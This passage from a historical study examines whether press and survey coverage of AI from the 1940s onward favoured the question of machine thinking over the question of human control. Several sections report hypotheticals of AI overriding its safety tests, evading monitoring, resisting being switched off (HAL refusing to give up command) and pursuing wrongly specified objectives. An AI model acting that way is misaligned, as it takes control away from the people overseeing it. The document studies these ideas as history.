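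Natale and Ballatore's most original argument is that critics helped to keep the idea of the thinking machine alive, because every attack gave it more space and attention. They compare this to parapsychology, where the quarrel between believers and sceptics sustains the whole field. They found critics in both magazines from the early 1960s, while optimism was still high. Histories of AI usually describe hype in that decade, followed by disappointment and an AI winter, when funding and interest fell.

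If Natale and Ballatore are right, people such as Jefferson, who wanted to dismiss the idea of a thinking machine, helped prolong the argument about it. That would explain how the question of whether machines can think could last for decades without anyone settling it. But this is an interpretation of what the articles contain, and Natale and Ballatore did not measure whether coverage grew after a dispute.

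Their sample also cannot show that the thinking question dominated the press. They left out *Popular Mechanics* and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, because they found too little relevant material there. This was sensible for a study of how the idea developed, but it means they chose magazines in which the idea was prominent. Both magazines they chose also had many scientists and engineers among their readers, so they are an uncertain guide to what everyone else was reading.

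The articles did include some worries about automation. In a later handbook chapter, Ballatore and Natale list the fears that went with the belief that computers would surpass people: unemployment, alienation, surveillance and excessive bureaucratic control. The last two fears are about officials using computers to control people, which is a different problem from whether people can control computers.

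### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The best-known figures on the control question come from Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million, and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how relevant and optimistic it was, and mark whether it expressed any of eight hopes or seven concerns. One of the concerns was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

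Workers marked concern about loss of control only 231 times in thirty years, in less than 3 per cent of the paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz then counted an article as expressing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs did. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times its 1980s level.

Even the figure of 231 depends on a generous rule for counting paragraphs. The three workers often disagreed, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of them had to mark a paragraph for it to count. They tested the possible rules on a different concern, military uses of AI, by personally checking every paragraph that at least one worker had marked. A rule's precision is the share of the paragraphs it selects that express the concern, and its recall is the share of all paragraphs expressing the concern that it selects.

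| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Fast and Horvitz required only one vote to mark a paragraph, because many of the concerns were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to analyse. As a result, about one in five of the marked military paragraphs, the only ones they checked, was a false alarm. If the same precision held for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be genuine. Nobody knows whether it did, and the number may be lower, because a killer drone is probably easier to recognise than a worry about control.

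The perfect recall figure is also higher than true recall, as Fast and Horvitz acknowledge. They checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had marked, so a rule requiring one vote was bound to find all the genuine ones among them. Any passage that all three workers missed would be left out of the figures.

Their definition of the concern matters more than the voting rule. Their examples of losing control are Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*. A worker with those examples in mind would be unlikely to have marked a paragraph about, say, the housing program that deletes complaints. The 231 mentions may therefore include many robot revolts and leave out some sober discussion of control.

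Most of the 231 mentions also probably date from 2009 or later. Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. The share of articles mentioning loss of control rose as well. Control was therefore a very rare subject in the paper's AI coverage during the last two decades of the period in dispute.

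These data can't show that the thinking question was responsible, because none of the fifteen categories covered thinking, understanding or consciousness. A paragraph about whether a chess computer really thinks would have received a mark only if it also expressed one of the listed hopes or concerns. Fast and Horvitz's figures therefore don't show how much of the coverage such paragraphs made up.

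The counts do offer a little evidence on the association route. The *Times* tags its articles with keywords, and Fast and Horvitz measured which keywords were most closely associated with AI. The link with "science fiction" was present throughout and peaked in the early 1990s. So when there was little other coverage of AI, readers often encountered it alongside science fiction, although the keywords don't show whether anyone dismissed an argument because of that association.

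Fast and Horvitz also tried to go back to 1956, but they had only short abstracts of articles for the earlier years. Over thirty years, they found 40 abstracts that mentioned AI, the first from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. The robots were mostly missiles in the 1950s and mostly spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. Journalists had been writing about electronic brains since 1946, and a search for "artificial intelligence" or "robot" would miss most of Martin's headlines, so the lack of earlier AI abstracts doesn't show that the *Times* ignored intelligent machines until 1977.

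### Two other long newspaper studies

Korneeva and Salge (2022), in *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, also used the *New York Times*, but from 1980 to 2020. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and six related terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural network", and kept only articles that used the terms at least twice. A check of 100 discarded articles had shown that AI was not their subject. This left 2,543 articles, very unevenly spread:

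| Period | Articles |
|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 162 |
| 1990–1999 | 106 |
| 2000–2009 | 144 |
| 2010–2020 | 2,131 |

From 1980 to 2009 the newspaper therefore published 412 articles with more than a passing mention of AI, or about one a month. This counts against the competition route, at least if it depends on newspaper space, because a large daily that published one such article a month could easily have found room for another. Editors might still have wanted only a few articles about AI and chosen ones about whether machines can think, but then their lack of interest in AI would need explaining first.

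Korneeva and Salge measured tone by counting positive and negative words from a standard dictionary. On average, 5.2 per cent of the words in an article were positive and 2.3 per cent negative, with little change over forty years. This method can't show what an article is about, so an enthusiastic article about a machine that thinks would score much the same as one about a machine with a reliable off switch.

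Korneeva and Salge also read the articles for recurring themes and found one close to the question of whether machines can think. In the 1990s, writers repeatedly asked whether computers were, or would become, smarter than people, especially after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Korneeva and Salge give no count of these articles. Comparing the intelligence of computers and people can also lead a writer either to the question of whether machines can think or to that of AI goals and control, as it did in Turing's broadcasts.

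Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, added the *Washington Post*. They collected 10,089 articles on AI and automation from the two papers between 1985 and 2020 and sorted them with a topic model, a program that groups articles by which words tend to occur together. Work was the most prominent of the ten topics it produced.

They then read 1,039 of the articles and identified ten frames, or ways of presenting the technology. The most common frames presented it as a helping hand, as falling short, or as a source of conflict. Two of the gloomier frames concern control. In what Cools and colleagues call the "Kasparov syndrome", machines threaten to overrule people, and in the "Frankenstein monster" frame people have already lost control. However, the examples they give for both frames are about machines taking jobs. A company that replaces its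 parcel sorters with a machine may still fully control it, so many of these articles probably didn't address the control question.

None of the ten frames is about whether machines think. This absence is more informative than the missing category in Fast and Horvitz's study because Cools and colleagues did not start with a fixed list, so they would have had a good chance of noticing if the thinking question had been central to a large share of the articles. It is some evidence against the first part of the claim, that the thinking question dominated, but only for the later years. The sample ends in 2020 and contains many articles from its last few years, and including automation brought in a lot of material about factories and offices, so an argument about machine minds in the 1980s could easily be missed.

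The two studies also differ on the tone of coverage. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over the whole period, while Cools and colleagues describe coverage as mostly dystopian until the end of the 1990s. The inclusion of automation may explain some of the difference, since fear of losing work was a large part of the pessimism.

### Coverage in the 2020s

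Recent studies show that control can get little coverage even when newspapers take a practical view of AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, all published in the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. More than half discussed technical shortcomings, but about 9 per cent mentioned unforeseen risks or a runaway process, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, the articles tended to criticise them as hype. Nine-tenths of the articles were mainly about the present, which suggests that newspapers neglected control because they write about products that people can already use.

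Coverage grew enormously after that. JRC (2025), the European Commission's research centre, counted 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. Fears for humanity's survival also became much more visible. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study which found that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change were common in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023. But effects on society and the economy still get the most attention, as *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found for two American newspapers.

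The latest studies also measure how often journalists write as if machines had minds. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) analysed 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. They found that language giving AI humanlike thoughts or feelings was present but did not dominate the coverage, and that it varied more between outlets than between regions. By contrast, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues found some humanlike description of AI in 88 per cent of the news articles they sampled.

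These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things. An article that uses "learns" once contains some humanlike description, even if the rest is about share prices. Researchers who instead counted how often particular mental verbs went with AI in a very large collection of news found that the pairings were rarer than earlier work had suggested, as one of them, Mackiewicz, told News From The States. A journalist who writes that a program "understands" a request has usually not considered whether it does. Counts of such language therefore measure a habit of speech, which may keep the question of whether machines think familiar, rather than discussion of that question.

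### A count that would test the competition route

To test whether the two questions competed for coverage, researchers would have to check the same articles for both, and allow for articles that deal with both or neither. They would also have to count the articles on each question as well as work out its share of the total. In an invented example, a newspaper publishes 20 articles on intelligent machines in an ordinary year, of which 8 are about thinking, 4 about control and 8 about something else. The next year a computer plays the world chess champion, and the paper publishes 30 articles, with 18 about thinking and the other two groups unchanged. Control's share has fallen from 20 per cent to about 13, but the number of articles about it is the same.

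If the competition route is right, the count for control would fall from 4 to perhaps 2. A rise to 6 would mean that the chess match had drawn attention to control. Comparing total coverage of thinking and control over many years would not settle the matter, because general interest in computers raises both. A chess match is useful because it increases coverage of thinking for reasons unrelated to control. Researchers could compare newspapers that gave the match a lot of space with newspapers that gave it little, and see whether coverage of control fell in the first group.

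Nobody appears to have made such a count. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which reviews large-scale studies of how people discuss AI, describes this field as still relatively small. Fast and Horvitz paid $3,825 to have their 8,000 paragraphs labelled, and labelling them again with a category for thinking would presumably cost about the same. That count would still begin only in 1986. To cover the four decades before that, someone would have to search for electronic brains, computers and cybernetics as well as AI, in archives much harder to search automatically.

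## How newspapers and magazines handled the two questions

Finding out what writers did with the control question after raising it requires reading their articles, not just counting them. The articles discussed here appeared between 1946 and 1996, mostly as long features on intelligent machines in American magazines for general or business readers. Some are well known, such as *Life*'s 1970 article about the robot Shakey. Others quote people who were already arguing about thinking machines, especially Wiener and Samuel.

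A selection like this can't show how often the press raised either question. It draws on features about intelligent machines, where the thinking question naturally comes up, and leaves out whatever journalists wrote about control under other headings, such as factory accidents or false alarms in missile-warning systems. But several of the newspaper clippings come from modern writers who were looking for old panics about technology and had little reason to collect calm articles, which biases the selection the other way. *Time* is also overrepresented because so much of its archive is online.

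### "The monster in control"

Some newspapers printed fears of losing control of electronic brains almost as soon as journalists began writing about them in the 1940s. This is evidence against the idea that the thinking question kept control out of the newspapers. According to Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, newspapers of the late 1940s and early 1950s warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". One article suggested that humans might die out as victims of their own inventions. *Mocking AI Panic* dates the monster warnings to the mid-1940s. Neither account names the newspapers, so it is unclear whether the warnings were front-page news or came from a few columnists.

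These warnings are evidence that the public did hear about control. But the quoted phrases only describe what defeat would be like, not what the machine would be trying to achieve or why nobody could stop it. Experts soon gave the obvious reply to a story about a monster, which is that the machine isn't one.

In the autumn of 1946 Lord Mountbatten, the British admiral, gave a speech that newspapers reported around the world. He said that engineers believed they could build an "electronic brain", and that a revolution of the mind was under way. *An "Electronic Brain"*, in the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1946), reported that he also said scientists had been too ready to sit in ivory towers and wash their hands of the results of their work. Hartree objected to the name "electronic brain" in a letter to *The Times* that year, but Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree* quotes him as saying that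 the implications of Turing's planned computer were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". The dispute that continued through Jefferson's lecture and Turing's paper was about Mountbatten's comparison of the machine to a brain, not his call for scientists to take responsibility for its effects.

Denying that computers were brains became a routine way to calm readers. Science News (1949) ran the headline "Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think". *Time*'s *600 Men & a Machine* described experts who hated the phrase "mechanical brains" and insisted that the machines "merely obey commands", while a minority were less sure. *Behind Giant Brains*, in Radio & Television News (1957), told of an office worker who kept calling his company's computer "the monster on the second floor", and replied that ENIAC was no more a monster than a thermostat. The comparison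 was meant to reassure people, but a thermostat is a good example of a mindless machine with an objective, and it will overheat a house if somebody sets it wrongly.

### The essay the *New York Times* asked for

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, asked Wiener to describe what "the ultimate machine age is likely to be". The essay never appeared. According to John Markoff, who told the story in the *Times* in 2013, Markel disliked the first draft and asked for another. In August an editor asked Wiener to resend the first draft so the paper could combine the two, adding that he might have "lost some of your best material". Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico, replied that getting the draft from his office would annoy several people, and he abandoned the project. The second draft sat in an MIT archive until a scholar found it in 2012.

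The letters suggest a muddle rather than a refusal, although Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* describes the editor as rejecting both drafts. The newspaper had sought out an essay about the consequences of machines, and its editors were still trying to print it when the author gave up. Nothing in the letters suggests that the editors would have preferred an article about whether machines think.

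The surviving draft of *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) shows what readers missed. Wiener compared arithmetic on paper, an abacus, a desk calculator and an electronic computer. He said that the desk calculator did not replace true thought, and that the computer differed from the calculator only in speed and in the complexity of its parts. He then described factories in which computers would read gauges, work valves and revise their own instructions based on the results. He warned that such machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". If they could learn, every degree of independence would be "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

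That is most of Wiener's 1960 argument, in language meant for a Sunday newspaper and without any claim that machines have minds. It would have appeared before Turing's paper on the imitation game. But Wiener also wrote of a genie that would not willingly go back into its bottle, so some readers would probably have imagined another monster.

Most of what the papers printed from Wiener at this time was about jobs. In August 1950 the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* summarised his view as "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will". The story, reproduced by Afflictor, described ruin by robot factories. *Time*'s *Come the Revolution* reported that Wiener addressed a society of managers at a dinner and "launched into his standard warning" about automatic factories arriving too quickly. Unemployment, rather than the question of whether machines can think, may have crowded out his argument about purposes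 in these two reports.

### Ruler or tool?

On 23 January 1950, *Time*'s cover showed Harvard's Mark III computer as a naval officer, with the caption "Can Man Build a Superman?", according to History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III*. *Time*'s article, *The Thinking Machine*, reported Wiener's forecast of a second industrial revolution and the complaints of colleagues who accused him of sensationalism. It then turned to a passage headed "What Is Thinking?", in which one side held that a machine that compares new figures with remembered ones might be thinking, while the other said that computers were "mere tools that do only what they are told". Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's Computation Laboratory, credited the machines with every attribute of human thought except imagination, which he could not define.

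*Time* raised the control question at the end of the article, under the heading "Ruler or Tool?" The writer imagined people specialising in narrow jobs that served the machines, until the machines ruled "perhaps without seeming to rule". This worry is more thoughtful than the monster because it doesn't require a revolt, only that people lose the ability to run things themselves. *Time* answered it with a joke about who gets the credit, and ended the article there. Aiken's young engineers said that they blamed a machine as if it were a person when it behaved badly, and called it a tool built by clever humans when it worked.

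The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) followed in February and featured mostly the same people. Its captions described Aiken as infuriated by any suggestion that a computer could think, and Wiener as finding a "startling similarity" between robots and the brain. John Kobler, who wrote the article, mentioned that a computer whose orders contain nonsense "will grind out nonsense", but he used the point to explain why mathematicians would keep their jobs. He also reported that Wiener was terrified by the possibilities of his own war work and would publish nothing that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Kobler assured his readers that the men who built the machines did not share such fears.

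Both magazines thus presented Aiken and Wiener as opponents over whether machines resemble minds. This framing made it easy for a reader who sided with Aiken to discount Wiener's warnings too, although the warnings did not depend on the resemblance. That inference does not appear in either article.

### "Machines That Think Held Evil"

Newspapers covered Wiener's lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which became his article in *Science*. One of the clippings Freethink reproduces is headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". *Time* called its January 1960 report "Revolt of the Machines". Wiener's main example was a machine that does exactly what its scoring rule rewards. The newspaper headline portrayed his machines as having minds and a moral character, and a revolt is close to the opposite of what he had described.

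Editors usually write headlines in a hurry, and the reports underneath may have been fairer. Wiener had also encouraged such headlines by talking about clever slaves and citing Samuel Butler, and some papers presented him as a better-educated Butler. Still, when Arthur Samuel answered Wiener, the headline was that "Electronic Brains Offer No Threat" of taking over the world. That was a reasonable reply to the headlines about Wiener but not to his argument. This is good evidence for the association route, since within weeks the public worry about purposes had become a worry about rebellious brains.

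By 1961, thinking machines were a subject of comic verse. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes a poem by Felicia Lamport in which the machines are "outwitting their masters" and scientists fear they will "make mincemeat of Wieners". Hong takes the poem as a sign that a Frankenstein-like fear was widespread. It may be, but the last rhyme suggests that Lamport also expected readers to find the fear funny.

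*Life* published a long feature that spring called "The Machines Are Taking Over", which Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* quotes at length. Its writer, Warren R. Young, explained that the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise patterns, had become so complex that its inventor could no longer predict how it would react to a new problem. An expert reassured him that humans would remain supreme "if they take care". Young then told a joke about a computer that answers the question of whether there is a God with "There is now". He had made one of Wiener's main points, that the makers of a learning machine lose their understanding of it, but he didn't tell readers what taking care would involve.

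### An interview with Wiener

In February 1964, *U.S. News & World Report* handled the two questions almost as a critic of the press might have wished. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the interviewer began by asking Wiener whether computers would someday "get the upper hand over men". Wiener said there was definitely a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude. When later asked whether computers think, he replied that they could learn to improve by examining their own performance, and that whether to call this thinking was "a terminological matter". They then discussed whether machines might learn more than people.

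Wiener said he would be surprised if nobody was considering a learning machine to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. He repeated his warning about war games that unless the criterion for winning was what people really wanted, the computer might "win the war technically and destroy everything". Nobody could fix this by asking an expert in nuclear war, because nobody had the experience to be one. Wiener suggested instead building systems that would work out what happens if people press the button in many different circumstances, and tell them when not to press it.

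U.S. News & World Report therefore gave its readers a clear account of the control question, with an example and a proposal, and dealt with the thinking question in a few words. This is strong evidence against a version of the claim in which the press could not look beyond whether machines had minds. But most of Wiener's answers were about human laziness and what he called the worship of gadgets. He said that if people were less smart than their machines, the result would be suicide rather than assassination.

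Alongside the interview, Robert Fano, director of MIT's computer research programme Project MAC, compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. The comparison leaves out the danger Wiener was describing, because a machine, unlike a knife, can pursue a bad criterion that a careful person has given it.

Wiener died later that year. In these articles he is the main source for nearly every serious discussion of control before 1964, so press coverage of the subject may have depended a good deal on one famous and very quotable professor.

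### *Fortune*'s three fears

The fullest treatment of both questions appeared in *Fortune* that October. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction, then named three fears. One was unemployment, which he said the magazine's series on computers had already covered. Another was that computers would become so intelligent that people would sink to a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". The last was that the computer's neat decisions would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves, including moral and social ones.

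This last fear is a practical form of the control question. Burck connected it to the fear of superior machines by an argument that shaped the rest of his article:

1. If the computer ever surpasses human brainpower, its judgments will be superior too.
2. In that case, the fear of people handing over their decisions would be "academic".
3. To appraise both fears, one must therefore examine research on artificial intelligence.

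The first step of the argument is wrong. Good judgment requires both predicting what each choice will lead to and caring about the right results. Greater intelligence helps with the prediction. Wiener's war-game machine might predict an enemy's moves better than any general and still choose a ruinous attack. If machines became much more intelligent than people, their objectives would matter more.

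Burck then spent most of his article on whether machines can think. Only the last of its ten sections is mainly about people leaving their judgment to computers. Much of the rest is about learning, creativity and imitating the brain. Burck reported that programming a computer to write like Shakespeare might take more talent than Shakespeare had, and he printed some computer-generated verse. In this article, the question of whether machines can think did take up space that might have gone to control, but one article can't show whether this was true across the press.

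Burck relied heavily on Samuel in discussing the fear of superior machines. Samuel scoffed at the idea that a machine would have a will of its own. He expected programs to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but he thought people would stay on top because they would first have to gain greater understanding and show the programs how. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. But he thought the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of a brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a coronary on the same night.

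Burck added an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His own figures give a very different answer. He said that the brain has roughly 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, so the cost would be

10¹⁰ × $0.05 + 10¹⁰ × 100 × $0.01 = $10.5 billion

The quintillion-dollar estimate was nearly a hundred million times too high, because building a brain would cost that much only if every cell connected to every other cell. Even at the correct price, a copied brain was unlikely, since nobody knew how to wire one. The exception also missed Wiener's point, because a machine does not need to resemble a brain to pursue the wrong objective.

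Burck then turned to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who denied that existing or proposed programs thought as people do. Neisser said that human thought is part of a person's growth, is bound up with feelings, and serves many motives at once, while a computer works only on the problem somebody has assigned it. Jefferson might have agreed, but Neisser, unlike Samuel, found this difference worrying because computer intelligence is "shallowly motivated". If machines really thought as people do, he said, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men".

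Neisser accepted that this hardly matters in technical work, where success is easy to define. In social, economic or military decisions, though, people judge success by many subtle standards. They also expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing in unforeseen circumstances, whereas a computer could deal only with situations its programmer had anticipated.

Neisser's case does not fit the claim well, because the question of whether machines think led him directly to the question of control. On the conditional route, people stop worrying when they hear that machines have no minds, but hearing this made Neisser start to worry. A public debate about machine minds could therefore have made people more alert to control, if more participants had reasoned as he did.

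Burck also summarised an article from *Science* by the psychologist Arthur Kobler and David Johnson of the University of Washington. They described a computer that plans a highway from physical measurements and takes no account of the ugliness it will create. They feared that military systems would react before the people nominally in charge had time to make a judgment. They wrote that machines should not act on human affairs without human oversight until people could "determine more perfectly what we want from the machines".

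Burck replied that the warnings came from supposition, not experience. That was largely true in 1964, but people would need to prevent a badly programmed nuclear war before experiencing one. He also said that "the very fact that the warnings have been given" showed that people were unlikely to overlook them, but by that reasoning nobody would ever need to act on a warning. His best reply was that a company that surrendered its judgment to a machine would lose to smarter competitors.

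Competition corrects some bad objectives, but only if somebody survives the mistake and the harm falls on whoever made it. Wiener's bottle manufacturer went bankrupt, and other manufacturers could learn from it. But an ugly highway may not hurt its planners, and a firm can prosper for years with a program that maximises profit at other people's expense.

Burck gave business readers the main arguments about the control question and said that only fools would ignore them, but then told readers they probably had little to worry about. His case rested partly on the belief that machines have no will. But *Fortune* was writing for people whose companies were buying computers, and it might well have ended a series about computers cheerfully anyway.

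Six months later *Time* published its second cover story on computers, *The Cybernated Generation*. By then, according to *Time*'s *The Computer in Society* (2013), the number of computers in use had grown from 100 in the mid-1940s to more than 22,000, and they controlled the flow of electric current for much of the country. *The Cybernated Generation* predicted that the idea of humanlike intelligence in a machine would become "part of folklore". It ended one passage with Wiener's warning that machines would make supreme demands on people's honesty and intelligence.

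The same passage contains a small example of a control failure. A computer set to choose ideal marriage partners paired a brother with his sister. Presumably the two matched well on whatever the program measured, and nobody had instructed it to exclude relatives. *Time* offered this as evidence that computers still had a lot to learn about life, but it could equally have used the story to show that the programmer had forgotten to specify a requirement.

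### Shakey

In 1970 *Life* sent Brad Darrach to the Stanford Research Institute to see Shakey, a wheeled robot that understood about 100 words of English and could push a ramp up to a platform, roll up the ramp and knock a block off the platform. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that the computer controlling it "demonstrates that machines can think", and that he got gooseflesh when he realised the robot was thinking the same thing he was.

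Darrach considered the thinking question settled and spent much of the rest of the article on control. Businesses, telephone networks and power grids already depended on computers, and the experts he interviewed expected governments to hand computers more and more decisions about the economy and defence. He asked what guarantee people had that the machines would always consider human interests. Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher at MIT, said there was none unless people provided it, and that this would be hard because people could not guarantee that even their own decisions served their interests.

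Programmers could make a computer test important decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous computer might write another program that overrode the test. Darrach explained that this would not require "computer malice", only that the machine's creativity overcame the restraints on it. Checking what the machine was doing might not help either, because large computers were already hard to monitor.

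Darrach also asked why people couldn't just unplug the machine. In 1951, Turing had mentioned switching off the power without saying what might prevent it. Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave the United States at the mercy of the Russians. People would hesitate to switch the system off because they depended on it. He and his colleague Seymour Papert thought that the "problem of computer control" had to be solved before anyone put computers in charge of essential systems. Minsky said that he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, but that its officials did not seem to understand.

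In 1970 a popular magazine published a discussion of control that covered dependence, monitoring, safeguards and the off switch, because the writer believed that machines could think. In this case, the question of whether machines can think drew attention to control instead of taking attention away from it.

Darrach tied all of it to very bad forecasts. He quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "three to eight years", followed within months by one of incalculable power. Other researchers told him 15 years. Darrach was not a careful reporter (he called Turing "Ronald"), so the quotations need some caution. But his readers had no reason to doubt them, and by 1978 anyone who remembered the article could see that the machine had not arrived. They could easily have dismissed the problem of control along with the timetable. There is no evidence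 that they did, but it would fit the association route, with a failed forecast in place of the monster.

### Should a machine think?

*Time*'s later essays contain two opposite answers to the argument that machines have no will. In one, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, from the late 1970s, the NASA scientist Robert Jastrow took up the objection that computers lack the drives of living creatures and replied that people can program in whatever drives are useful. His example was Samuel's checkers program, which learned much faster once Samuel made it look further ahead when it was losing. Jastrow called this programming in "the will to win". *Fortune* had used Samuel and the same program to reassure its readers that machines have no will. "We are still in control", Jastrow wrote, before forecasting that computers would begin to match the reasoning power of the brain in the 1990s.

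Roger Rosenblatt took the other side in *Time*'s *The Mind in the Machine* in 1982. He said people wanted to know whether computers can think, which was a technical question, and whether they should, which was a moral one. His answer to the technical question was yes and no. Computers could calculate, recognise patterns and make decisions, but they were incapable of hundreds of other kinds of thinking and lacked desire. Rosenblatt noted that computers had worked at practically every stage of the Apollo moon landing, but said that people got to the moon because they wanted to go.

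He wrote that the question "Should a machine think?" then "answers itself". He thought that because machines could think only "in limited terms", they should do as much thinking as possible. He conceded that he might be wrong about the limits, but said that people would still want more than any machine could. He told *Time*'s readers that only "a handful of zealots and hysterics" seriously believed that machines endangered the human mind.

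Rosenblatt's essay takes the conditional route in an unusually pure form, but its first sentence contains a counterexample, a factory robot that had crushed a man to death in Japan the year before. That robot could think only in very limited terms and had no desires. Someone might have asked what made it move while a man was within reach, and whether anybody could have stopped it. Rosenblatt mentioned the death only to say that it had done little to silence talk of a threat to "human preeminence", and then moved on to Butler and science fiction.

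Rosenblatt missed another example of control in his account of the moon landing. The lunar module's computer signalled to Neil Armstrong that he had five seconds to decide whether to go ahead. Someone had designed the system so that a person made that decision, and had set how long he would have. Rosenblatt took the episode as evidence about human desire.

*Time* named the computer its Man of the Year for 1982. In the accompanying story, *The Computer Moves In*, Otto Friedrich brought up HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that murders astronauts who might challenge its command of the flight. He asked whether a computer could be made to think as HAL seemed to, and answered that "computers do not think" but only simulate many of the brain's processes. He then turned to how computers would affect people's thinking. HAL's refusal to give up command is a control problem whether HAL thinks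 or only simulates thinking, but Friedrich did not address that problem in his answer.

### Deep Blue

In February 1996 Garry Kasparov lost a game to IBM's Deep Blue but won the match. *Time* responded with a cover story, *Can Machines Think?*, in which Robert Wright (1996) described the Turing test and then a dispute among philosophers about consciousness. Daniel Dennett thought that scientists had reduced the mystery to manageable problems, while David Chalmers thought that progress in AI was deepening it. Wright illustrated the mystery with Cog, a robot under construction at MIT that would pull its hand away from a harmful object. Engineers could explain the movement entirely by the flow of data, so Wright asked why people feel pain as well.

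Wright never raised the control question, which writers in the earlier articles had at least mentioned before joking about it or setting it aside. A chess match gave him little reason to bring it up, because Deep Blue's makers knew exactly what they wanted it to do, the rules of chess defined winning completely, and the machine could affect nothing beyond the board. Deep Blue's victory in the 1997 rematch also suggested a question about intelligence, and Korneeva and Salge found that writers at the *New York Times* again asked whether computers were becoming smarter than people.

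Chalmers's argument could still have led Wright to the question of AI goals and control. If physical processes explain everything a machine does, and consciousness is something extra, people can try to predict what the machine will do without first deciding whether it is conscious. Wright instead treated the argument as a puzzle about why people have feelings, and ended his article with Turing's remarks about souls.

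## What surveys and experiments show about public beliefs

Surveys are a more direct guide to public opinion than the press, because an article about thinking machines may leave readers with beliefs its writer never intended. From 1963 onwards, researchers asked people whether they agreed with statements about computers. Most of the statements discussed here were about usefulness, intelligence, jobs or privacy, and very few were about what goals a machine might pursue.

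### Lee's two views of the computer

Robert S. Lee surveyed Americans' attitudes to the "electronic computer" in 1963 and published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. He used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that the same people tend to accept or reject together. Each group suggests an underlying attitude, called a factor. A statement's loading, usually between −1 and 1, measures how closely the answers to it follow that factor.

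According to *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (Noble and O'Connor, 1986), Lee found two factors, a view of the computer as an instrument of human purposes and a view of it as a relatively autonomous entity. Other researchers call these the "beneficial tool" and "awesome thinking machine" views. The two factors were independent, so knowing that someone thought computers useful gave little indication of whether that person also saw them as thinking machines.

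This result suggests that people may have merged the thinking and control questions rather than neglected control. If they saw thinking and autonomy as a single thing, they had one question, which was whether computers were becoming beings that think and act on their own. Anyone who then decided that computers can't think would have dismissed both worries, as the conditional route predicts.

However, the wording of Lee's statements gives this idea only limited support. Martin lists five that express the thinking-machine view:

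- computers can think as a human being thinks
- they make you feel that machines can be smarter than people
- there is no limit to what they can do
- electronic brain machines are strange and frightening
- computers are so amazing that they stagger your imagination

None of the five statements mentions a machine acting against anybody's wishes, or people being unable to stop it. The statement about limits comes closest, but someone could believe it of a computer that always does what its owner wants. People who believed that computers can think were more likely to find them frightening, but that doesn't show what frightened them. The idea of autonomy comes mainly from the researchers' description of the pattern.

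Martin largely blames newspaper headlines for the view that machines can think, and reports that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 still found a significant number of people who held it.

### Thinking and taking over in Canada

A survey that asked about both thinking and taking over is a better test of whether people merged the two questions. In June 1971 a Toronto research company put such statements to 1,030 people across Canada, on behalf of the federal Department of Communications. Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) gives both the percentages and the loadings. The researchers found seven factors, and named the largest "Depersonalization/Loss of Control" and one of the smaller ones "Supermachine". These are some of the statements in each:

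| Statement | Factor | Loading | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are going too far in using computers | Loss of control | 0.63 | 43% |
| Computers will cause unemployment | Loss of control | 0.62 | 71% |
| Computers will take over our personal lives | Loss of control | 0.56 | 28% |
| Individuals are just becoming numbers | Loss of control | 0.56 | 62% |
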